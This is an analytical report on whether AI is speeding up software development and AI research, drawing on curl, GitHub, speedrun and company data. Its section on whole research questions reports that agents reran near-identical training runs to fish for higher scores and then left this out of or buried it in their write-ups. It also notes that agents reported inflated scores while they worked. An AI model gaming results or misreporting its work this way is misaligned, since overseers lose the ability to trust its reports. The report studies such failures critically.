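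Thirteen days after the 45 findings arrived, the curl project had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems, so the median wait was less than two weeks. This doesn't show that AI made fixing faster. Stenberg writes that the suggested patches were sometimes almost right, but that fixes more often took human effort. In May he was already spending nearly all his working time on vulnerability reports, so some of the speed came from time taken away from other work.

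AI also helped bring in more people to fix bugs. *Daniel's week* for 21 November 2026 reports that curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record, and that many of the newcomers had at least some help from AI. Volunteers were picking up AI-found bugs and sending fixes, although Stenberg was spending more of his own time on reviews. When the scanner produced 25 more findings in early December, the team postponed them all until after the next release, according to *Daniel's week* for 5 December 2026.

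curl had published 45 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-September. It added 24 in its October release, according to *Daniel's week* for 16 October 2026, and had 19 more ready for December, which would bring the year's total to 88. In April, Stenberg had expected about 50.

Human decisions also left gaps in curl's data. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, which Stenberg had announced two weeks earlier in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Monthly report counts would therefore fall to zero and then rise again. If a researcher found a vulnerability on 5 July and reported it on 3 August, a fix time measured from the report date would also be about four weeks too short. Stenberg found the reports harder to count after the October move to GitHub.

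There is much less evidence from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In April, Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects saw the same trend, and people from more than two dozen projects said yes, including the kernel, Firefox, Git and Python. This suggests the surge was widespread, but people who had noticed nothing had less reason to answer, and the replies don't give volumes or fix times.

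These surges make the number of known bugs a poor measure of software quality. Firefox became safer in the month it fixed a record number of vulnerabilities. Many of the bugs AI found in curl were ones no user had ever run into, so leaving some of them open for months may do little harm.

### Measures of code quality

Researchers therefore also look for signs of trouble in the code itself. The main measures are:

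| Measure | What it counts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Static-analysis warnings | Possible faults that a program finds by reading the code without running it | Some are false alarms |
| Cognitive complexity | Points for loops, conditions and other breaks in the flow, with extra points when one is inside another | The total rises as a project grows |
| Duplication | Share of lines in blocks that also appear elsewhere in the project | Some repetition is harmless |
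| Reverts | Commits that undo earlier commits | People often repair a bad change without undoing it |

Cognitive complexity is meant to measure how hard code is for a person to follow. A loop scores one point and a condition inside it scores two, for a total of three. If the condition comes after the loop instead, the total is two.

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), He, Miller and colleagues used the code checker SonarQube to measure warnings, complexity and duplication in 806 GitHub projects that started using the Cursor editor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file. They compared these projects with 1,380 that hadn't adopted Cursor but had the same main language and similar activity over the previous six months. They used a version of difference-in-differences that predicts how each adopter would have developed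 without Cursor.

Commits rose 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, then returned to about the predicted level. Warnings and complexity rose and stayed up. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to projects that began receiving pull requests from agents and separated those that already used an AI editor from those with no sign of one.

| | Adopters / controls | Commits | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
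|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 806 / 1,380 | +3%* | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Agents, no earlier AI editor | 401 / 606 | +36% | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| Agents, after an AI editor | 117 / 73 | +3%* | −6%* | +19%* | +43% |

\* Not statistically significant.

Agents mainly sped up projects that had not used an AI tool before, but complexity rose both in those projects and in ones that had. Agarwal and colleagues put the rise at about 39%, which gives the two groups equal weight. Weighting by the number of projects gives 37%.

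The results for projects with an earlier AI editor are less certain. The group is small, and its complexity was already above the predicted level two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the rise. These projects were also more popular, with a median of 423 stars compared with 68. They might have gained less speed because they were busy and established, since the busiest developers also gained least from agents in Demirer and colleagues' study.

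He and colleagues argue that the extra complexity slows later work. They write that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added in the following month by 64.5%, but the coefficient they report (−0.718, on logarithms) implies a cut of 1 − 2^−0.718, or 39%. On that basis, the 42% rise in complexity would reduce added lines by about 22%, far too little to cancel the early gain. They also suspect that many developers tried Cursor and gave it up, which fits the finding that the speed gain lasted in projects that kept editing their Cursor files.

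### Projects that write instructions for their agents

These averages may hide large differences between teams. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues split the projects in Agarwal and colleagues' data by whether they had committed instructions or settings for AI tools, such as coding rules in a CLAUDE.md file. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose 53% without such files and 27% with them. Warnings rose 24% without them and 14% with them, and commits rose 38% and 28%.

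The difference between the groups is less certain than it appears from these figures. On a logarithmic scale, the two estimates for complexity are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. If they are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.09 to 0.46, so the true difference could be zero. This is only a rough check because the groups share controls.

The timing also makes it harder to credit the instructions. Among projects that had such files and no earlier AI editor, only 3.8% committed them before the month they adopted an agent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that if teams wrote instructions because quality was slipping, the true benefit is larger than measured. But if careful teams are more likely both to write instructions and to keep their code simple, or if they use better models, the true benefit is smaller. The researchers say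 they can't separate these explanations.

### Whether the measures predict faults

More warnings and more complexity matter mostly if they lead to more faults or slower work later. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for faults directly in the merged pull requests they studied. They found commits with words such as "bug" or "fix" in their messages, then traced the lines each one changed back to the previous commit that had changed them. This method, called SZZ, treats that earlier commit as the source of the fault.

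The study split each project's period of agent use into quarters. In every quarter, agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to contain a commit that SZZ identified as the source of a fault. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, and even then it was negligible. This is some evidence against the idea that agents' code is full of hidden bugs, but it covers only changes that reviewers had accepted, and agents may have been given safer work such as documentation.

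The result is consistent with the rise in complexity. A project can become harder to understand while each pull request remains as likely as before to contain a fault. If agents let the project merge twice as many pull requests at that fault rate, it will merge about twice as many faults.

The share of agents' pull requests with a fault also fell over time, most clearly between the second and third quarters. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models improved and that developers learned to work with them. But there was less time to find faults in later pull requests before data collection ended in November 2025. Treating a pull request as fault-free because no fault has been found yet is the same mistake as leaving open bugs out of an average fix time.

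### Code size and newer models

Warnings and complexity are totals for a whole project, so they rise as the project grows. In a second analysis that controlled for code size, He and colleagues found that 10% more code was associated with about 8% more warnings and complexity. With size controlled for, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. That 9% is relative to what the previous month's complexity would predict, so it could build up over time. It is unclear why the two analyses differ so much, since the first also adjusted for lines of code.

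Dividing complexity by code size can hide an increase in total complexity. Suppose a project grows from 10,000 lines to 15,000 and its complexity from 500 points to 700. Total complexity is up 40%, but complexity per 1,000 lines has fallen from 50 to about 47. If the agent wrote three lines where a person would have written two, the per-line figure makes the code look easier to maintain than it is, because maintainers still have 700 points of complexity to deal with. Reporting both figures makes this visible.

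Newer models might give different results. Both studies use data from before late November 2025, when adopters' commits jumped after the release of Opus 4.5. In the passage Schneier quotes, Mozilla says that a scan with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in one version of Firefox, and a scan with Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 two versions later. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but a twelvefold difference within a few months makes it risky to assume that findings about 2025's tools still hold.

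The measures may also stop tracking code quality. He et al. note that complexity scores were designed for code that people write, and it isn't known whether code that is hard for a person to follow also slows an agent down. If a project's instructions tell the agent to run the code checker and clear every warning before finishing, the warning count will fall whether or not the code has fewer faults.

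Repeating the studies on projects that adopted agents in 2026 would help, though few projects without AI remain for comparison. One alternative is to follow projects that already use agents and check whether new code gets simpler, per task, after a better model comes out. Another is to count how many merged pull requests people revert within 30 days, since a revert means a person decided the change was wrong.

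Tests of code quality based on later faults now also have to account for AI bug-hunting. Applied to Firefox, SZZ would trace April's 423 fixes to the code they changed, some of it 20 years old, and make that code look worse than code nobody has scanned yet. The safest comparison is between pull requests from agents and from people that the same projects merged in the same month for similar tasks, using survival curves for the time until someone fixes a fault in each.

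## Judging whether AI research itself is speeding up

An analyst looking for a speedup in AI research can start with the code of organisations that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studies 2,135 public repositories from 224 such organisations. It includes all public repositories from the 179 organisations that mainly develop AI, but only the AI repositories from the other 45, which are broader organisations such as Google and Microsoft.

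The researchers measured how much code contributors submit and how closely other people review it, to learn whether people still understand the code that AI writes for them. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their search found no AI-marked work, with October 2025 through June 2026. They counted only reviews and merges within eight weeks of a pull request's opening, so that older pull requests had no advantage over recent ones.

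Regular contributors submitted a median of about 6,300 lines in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026, a rise of 183%. Among those with visible AI use, the rise was 202%. About 17% of pull requests showed a sign of AI use by the end of the study period, up from 3% in late 2025. That 17% is a lower bound for the organisations in the study, but perhaps not for AI organisations in general, because the researchers left out organisations with almost no AI-marked pull requests.

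### What the rise in lines means

The 183% figure is close to the AI users' 202% partly because it covers all contributors, 60% of whom are AI users. The fairer comparison is with the 135 contributors who showed no sign of AI use, whose median output rose 132%. AI users' output therefore grew 3.02-fold and the others' 2.32-fold, a gap of about 30%. The gap ranges from 29% to 53% under four other rules the study tried for who counts as a regular contributor.

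The gap understates AI's effect if some of the 135 used AI without leaving a mark, which is likely, since Codex's command-line tool leaves none by default. It overstates the effect if people started using agents because they had more to build. The study also doesn't explain why the other contributors' output more than doubled. Hidden AI use could have caused much of that increase, but so could the money flowing into AI companies.

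The choice of contributors may also inflate the growth. Each had to open at least five pull requests in each of the four quarters studied and average at least ten per quarter. Only 337 of 4,924 insiders (people with a formal role in a repository) qualified. People who stay active at one organisation for more than two years often take charge of more of its code, so their output might have grown without AI.

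The averaging rule also favours growth, because three of the four quarters are recent. Someone with 5 pull requests in early 2024 and 12 in each later quarter qualifies, while someone with 12 in early 2024 and 5 in each later quarter doesn't. Dropping the rule makes little difference, adding only 11 people and lowering the rise from 183% to 175%. But every version of the panel requires people to stay active throughout. Choosing contributors by their activity in early 2024 alone, and counting zero pull requests for any quarter after they stopped, would show how much this requirement affects the rise.

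Lines of code are also the measure that rose most when developers in Demirer and colleagues' study adopted agents. Bodkin and colleagues count lines added plus lines deleted, including automatically generated files and unmerged code.

Their own totals show less sign of a speedup, because most of the growth in pull requests came with more people. Pull requests from human accounts rose 3.87-fold, from 66,095 in the first quarter of 2024 to 255,580 in the second quarter of 2026. The number of people opening them rose 3.96-fold, from 9,571 to 37,897, so pull requests per person fell slightly, from 6.9 to 6.7. Regular contributors may still have sped up, since newcomers who open one pull request lower the average and the later quarter covers more repositories. The share of all pull requests merged within eight weeks also fell, from 75% to 57%.

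### Less review per line

By June 2026, reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on AI-marked pull requests, and 46% as many on the rest. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a hint that people are reviewing code less attentively.

Much of the fall in comments per line comes from longer pull requests, though. The study's monthly totals give an average of 366 lines per reviewed pull request in early 2024, compared with 603 in June 2026 for those without AI marks and 772 for those with them. Comments per pull request fell by only a quarter in both groups, from about 1.45 to 1.1. Each line gets less than half the scrutiny it used to if the extra lines are substantive, but reviewers may be missing little if many of them are padding or generated files.

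The share of pull requests reviewed by another person stayed near 80% for those without AI marks and was about 70% for those with them. The biggest change was among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Their share of all merged pull requests rose from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% by mid-2026, while the share of their work that a person reviewed fell from about half to 20%. In repositories active in every quarter studied, that reviewed share fell only to 44%.

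These figures suggest that human attention is growing more slowly than code, which could limit how much of the extra code is useful. They don't show whether anyone learned anything about AI, because a pull request to an AI library may only correct its documentation. Frequent releases of AI packages may not reflect new knowledge either. To see research progress, it helps to fix a goal in advance and measure how the resources researchers need to reach it change over time.

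### Records for training speed

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants use eight H100 chips and finish when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls to 3.28. Extra code doesn't improve a result unless it makes training faster.

In an April note, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, or a halving about every four and a half months.

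Even the speedrun records partly reflect existing research. METR sorted them by where their ideas came from, with help from Claude Code. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it another 3 times faster, and ideas invented in the speedrun another 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, directly imported ideas therefore account for more than half of the progress. Inventions account for a third of the records since January 2025, compared with one of the first twenty.

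That early invention was Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters (its internal values) during training. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it. Other tricks may work only at the scale of the speedrun's model, which has 124 million parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more.

The official history credits AI agents with four of the 77 records, each time alongside a person. METR rates all four as shallow or moderate, though many recent human records were no deeper. One agent, Station, found that the program had not been applying one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

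The contest's history has some of the same gaps as GitHub's. It leaves out failed attempts and the cost of the agents' computing, and entrants don't have to say when an idea came from a chatbot.

The dates of the records alone can't show uplift either, since more people may have joined or spent longer on the problem. In July, METR (2026) estimated the effort involved by interviewing two prolific contributors and having a language model judge recent entries. Making training 1% faster took roughly 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,400, and this had stayed fairly stable since January 2025. METR found the stability surprising, because people usually find the easy improvements first. AI tools may have offset the growing difficulty, but newly published ideas to copy may have done so too, and two interviews and a model's guesses aren't enough to tell which. A contest that required entrants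 to log their hours, computing costs and use of AI would give much better evidence.

### Automated research loops

In an automated research loop, an agent changes a training program, runs it, keeps the change if the score improves, and tries again. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built one called autoresearch. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements for a small language model. Applied together to a larger model, they made training 11% faster.

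The test on a larger model makes this convincing, because an agent that tries 700 changes will find some that look good by chance or work only on the model it used. If the agent had committed every experiment, GitHub would have shown 700 commits for 20 useful changes.

The computing company Prime Intellect has run larger loops on another speedrun track, which counts training steps instead of minutes. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Codex and Claude Code made about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Their best result set a record of 2,930 steps, only 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

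A later experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covers 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The models started from a program that needed 3,290 steps. A person had submitted a claim of 2,600 steps, but the contest hadn't yet accepted it.

| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
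| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

The models mostly produced similar ideas but differed in how carefully they experimented. Weaker ones dropped an idea after a single bad run, or attributed a crash in their own code to the idea. Stronger ones repeated borderline results and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Experimenting carefully is part of a researcher's job and takes more than writing code.

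None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients resembled published ones, which the models may have remembered. The table shows each model's best run, and the most promising runs got extra time. Fewer steps don't guarantee faster training, because a method can make each step slower.

METR compared the costs of agents and people directly, starting agents from the speedrun's March 2026 record. It defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than a person only below that budget. After METR had spent more than $10,000, the agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. METR's rounded figure for human work is $2,500 per 1% improvement, so even the best agent was cheaper than a person only for roughly the first 1.2%.

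The scores agents reported while working were too high. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found none when it retested their programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of their changes. Newer models would probably do better, judging by the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in the table.

### Why faster coding needn't mean faster research

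Writing code is only part of research, so speeding it up has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose a project takes ten weeks of human work, six of which are coding, and AI makes coding three times faster. The coding now takes two weeks and the project takes six, so

speedup = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/3) ≈ 1.67.

By Amdahl's law, the project would be only 2.5 times faster even if coding took no time. Extra checking also lowers the gain. If the researcher needs another week to check the agent's code, the speedup falls to 10/7, or 1.43.

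The calculation leaves out computing power. A group that already keeps its computers busy 80% of the time can run at most 1.25 times as many experiments, however quickly it prepares them. Chan and colleagues list limited computing power as one of the factors that could reduce any acceleration from AI. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks its setup was wasteful.

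Researchers can partly work around the limit by choosing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models. How far this gets them depends on how well thought can replace computing power. The formula that Demirer and colleagues used for software production can illustrate this:

research pace = [0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

L is the factor by which researchers' work speeds up while computing power stays fixed. The weights of 0.5 are an assumption. As before, σ measures how easily one input can substitute for the other, and when σ equals 1 the formula becomes the square root of L.

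| Researchers' work speeds up by | Pace if σ = 0.25 | Pace if σ = 1 | Pace if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 times | 1.18 | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| 10 times | 1.26 | 3.16 | 4.33 |

The three assumptions give similar answers for a modest speedup but vastly different ones for a tenfold speedup. This is one reason people who agree about how good coding agents are can still disagree about how fast AI research will go. Public code can't resolve this disagreement, because GitHub doesn't record how much computing power a research group has or how long its experiments wait to run.

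The 60% share for coding is also invented, and real shares vary between projects. The research group Epoch AI has divided AI research and development into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Combining these ratings with the hours researchers spend on each task would give the calculation a better basis.

### Giving agents a whole research question

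Two tests from 2026 gave agents research to do from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. The models had to invent a better method of post-training, the later training that shapes how a language model behaves. The test compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

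On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. When the researchers compared results after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up left them out. A person who has to check every result this way loses much of the time the agent saves.

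Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, didn't match the paper's results, even though the paper was probably in their training data. Owen and Bye conclude that models struggle both to come up with ideas and to carry them out.

The test covers one problem and measures gains against a method that worked well enough to publish. Many human projects fail, so achieving 15% of this method's gain doesn't mean achieving 15% of what a typical researcher would have with the same chips.

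In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no single score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was how to detect when a model's input data no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and further credit for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

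The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, although the organisers had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents. In a survey before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, often close to the authors' own, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers pointed out basic flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing course, and both agents finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

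The graders may have been harsher because they knew that AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Two papers are also a small sample. But the criticisms were about basic problems, such as drawing broad conclusions from a few failed attempts, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex failed in much the same ways.

These two projects show how public code can mislead readers. Their repositories contain working programs, hundreds of experiments and a script that reproduces the results, so they would look like productive research by nearly any count of activity.

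### The case that research is speeding up anyway

The strongest reply is that both tests measure whether AI can replace a researcher, but AI can speed up research just by helping one. A person who chose the question, noticed the weak datasets and told the agent to start again might have finished Kirgis and colleagues' projects much sooner than without AI. METR makes a similar point about its speedrun results, which compare people alone with agents alone and leave out people working with agents. The 1.8-fold speedup in METR's pilot with Fable 5 suggests such help can be large.

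Engineering may also be the main thing holding research back. In *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), AI researchers said that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and most predicted that AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly speed up AI research. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that this has happened, because AI now does much of the coding and so speeds up everyone who works on AI. AI companies' reports on their own automation suggest the same.

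AI is also entering other stages of research, at least where success is easy to measure. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search the literature, propose training methods and test them against ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. But the human researchers had at most eight hours each, and METR notes that agents tend to beat people on small budgets and fall behind on large ones.

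The results fit together fairly well if AI speeds up research most where a quick, reliable score exists. There are such scores for training speed and known kinds of bad behaviour, but not for deciding whether a negative result means anything. How much this speeds up the field depends on the share of AI research that has such a score, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know what that share is at leading companies.

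Automating engineering could still speed up AI research, even if AI contributes no good ideas. If engineering takes 60% of the human work and agents can now do nearly all of it, projects could go up to 2.5 times faster where computing power isn't the limit. A public contest that recorded hours and computing costs could detect a gain of that size, because the human work behind each 1% improvement should fall from 16 hours to about six, unless the remaining improvements had become harder to find.

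## Building an early warning of automated AI research

An early warning should be for a specific event and come soon enough for someone to act on it. False alarms must be rare enough that people keep paying attention, and someone must decide in advance how to respond to an alarm. Public software records can't meet all of these requirements on their own, but they can help show when to look more closely.

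### Choosing the event

People use "automated AI research" for several different events. The most extreme is an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, which hasn't happened yet, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, suggests that planners rethink their assumptions at less extreme points: if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, or if agents can finish software projects lasting several weeks by themselves.

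Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a speed threshold in Anthropic's safety policy with two conditions. The company must observe or expect its AI's capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the work. Automation, rather than more computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

That event may already have happened. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, and Cotra, who works at METR but not on that investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it. A warning system built now would therefore need to detect a later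 event, such as AI choosing which research to do.

The time needed to confirm an alarm also matters. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later. At twice its old pace, a company makes 32 weeks' worth of progress in that time.

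There is also no agreed response. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of automation, but neither has proposed values at which it would limit its work.

### Which signs come early

The table sorts public traces by when they would probably change if AI took over most of the work of AI research. Leading signs change before that shift, coincident signs at about the same time, and lagging signs afterwards.

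| Trace | Likely timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pull requests that agents open | Leading, by an unknown amount | AI can write most of the code while people still direct the research |
| Commits and merged pull requests in AI projects | Leading, by an unknown amount | They mostly follow the automation of coding |
| Released models' results on research tasks | Leading for most organisations, possibly lagging for the companies that built the models | Companies use new models before releasing them |
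| Human work needed for each gain in a public training contest | Coincident for open research | It measures a research result directly |
| Releases, new packages and new apps | Lagging, or unrelated | Review and publication come after coding, and newcomers publish many of them |
| Complexity and later faults | Lagging | They take months to build up |

How much warning commits give depends on the event being predicted. A rise in commits would be a sign that AI is taking over coding at that time, but it could come years before AI takes over research, or without research ever being automated.

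### A test on past dates

One way to judge these signs is by what an observer could have learned from them at the time. Three series began growing faster at different dates.

| Series | Faster growth began | When outsiders could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests and new repositories on GitHub | Early 2025 | After some months of counting events, or in autumn 2025 from GitHub's annual report |
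| New apps on Apple's store | During 2025 | After some months, for anyone saving snapshots of the store |
| New packages on PyPI | March 2026 | April 2026 |

Even someone with immediate access to the data has to wait for a change to stand out. Suppose a count normally grows 25% a year, and monthly figures vary around that trend with a standard deviation of 8%. If growth rises to 50% a year, it takes about ten months for the count to get 16%, or two standard deviations, above the old trend. If growth rises to 100% a year, it takes about four months.

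An observer in the summer of 2025 could have seen that programmers were merging more code. But GitHub had recently released a free version of Copilot, which brought in new users, and METR had just found in a trial that AI slowed experienced developers down. The observer could reasonably have concluded that activity was rising but the effect on research was unknown.

By the end of 2025, the rise in apps would have been some evidence that AI was helping people publish software. It would have been little evidence that AI was speeding up research, since newcomers probably made many of the apps.

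The number of new PyPI packages jumped in March 2026, but on the 12th of that month the same observer could have read Gallagher and Dimmendaal's conclusion that few developers, if any, were getting a big boost from AI.

Public tests of AI models that spring also left it uncertain whether progress had sped up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model seemed ahead of the trend in agentic coding, but warned that one result might be a fluke. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It found no speedup on a fourth measure, but had too little earlier data to rule one out.

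METR's investigation now gives a rough date to compare with these signals. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the investigation compares Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If the acceleration began in October 2025, the signal from GitHub pull requests came at least six months early and the signal from PyPI packages came five months late. Lorica says that factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. If AI became the main cause only in early 2026, the PyPI signal was roughly on time.

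This is weak evidence that pull requests give early notice, because there is only one event to compare them with. The series were also chosen with hindsight. Someone choosing in 2024 might have picked SourceForge, where new titles never accelerated. They might also have set an alarm for unusually fast growth in GitHub contributions between economies, which would have gone off in the second quarter of 2020 because of the pandemic.

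### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the event happens in a given month. An alarm goes off 60% of the time when it happens and 5% of the time when it doesn't. In 1,000 such months, one would expect these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No event | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Only 12 of the 61 alarms, about 20%, would be correct. An alarm is 12 times as likely with the event as without it (60% versus 5%), so it raises the odds of the event from 2:98 to 24:98. Most alarms are still false because the event was so unlikely to begin with. A month without an alarm lowers the chance of the event from 2% to about 0.9%.

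Whether 20% is high enough to act on depends on the downsides of acting. A response that would prevent all the harm from the event is worth making if its downsides are less than a fifth as large as that harm. Recounting the data would easily pass this test, and an audit probably would too, but stopping a company's research might not.

If a second alarm had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would multiply the odds by 12 again when it went off. The chance of the event would then be about 75% when both alarms went off. But both would go off in only 36% of the months with an event, so waiting for both would miss nearly two thirds of events.

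If the two alarms share causes of error, the second adds much less evidence. Suppose that when one gives a false alarm, the other also gives one half the time. The second alarm then multiplies the odds by only 60/50, or 1.2, and the chance of the event rises from 20% to 23%.

Many public traces share causes of error. Commits and pushes can both jump when an agent's maker changes its default settings. A wave of hobbyists can raise the number of both new apps and new packages. Even counts from unrelated websites can give the same false alarm if AI has automated coding but not research. A training contest that records human hours is a better second signal than another count of code, because more code doesn't improve the contest's results.

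The error rates are hard to estimate. If an analyst tested an alarm on the 60 months from 2020 to 2024 and got three false alarms, the estimated false-alarm rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%. With the other assumptions unchanged, the probability of the event given an alarm could be anywhere from 8% to 55%. The 60% detection rate is even less certain, since there are almost no past events to test it on.

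### What the companies disclose

Another problem is that the most advanced research is private. Bodkin and colleagues note that AI companies used models such as Mythos and GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing them. Public code may therefore show what outsiders can do with older models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude Code's share of public GitHub commits at 4.5%. The 80% and 4.5% figures measure different things, but they show that a public average may reveal little about one company.

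Sarma and colleagues say the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. They think companies are best placed to track it, and that outsiders' inferences from indirect signals would be "far less reliable".

Anthropic's main published figure, reported by Bodkin and colleagues, is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. They count Claude as leading a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the company's research and development work.

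These shares don't measure the speedup. If the 26% were a share of researchers' hours and Claude reduced those hours to zero, researchers would work about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true speedup could be lower because people still supervise these tasks, or higher because Claude also helps with most other tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, gives a wider set of measures.

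| Measure | Result | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time | 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work in mid-August, less than one before June | Several agents may repeat the same work or fail |
| Median researcher's use of agents | Over $600 a day at the prices customers pay | Cost is not output |
| Experiments per active experimenter | In August, the highest since January 2025 | Computing power also grew |
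| Successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | A person stepped in at least once in over half | Covers only tasks with a clear outcome |
| High-level planning by agents | A very small share of the text they produce | Important decisions can be short |

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The measures fit the intern description fairly well, since agents are doing much more of the work while people still set priorities and often step in. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time.

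Companies may also describe the same evidence differently in public and in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

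Staff surveys are another weak point. METR (2026) concluded in May that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Estimates also differ on how much people's productivity gains speed up research progress. Anthropic claimed that doubling overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that people working about five times as fast would be enough.

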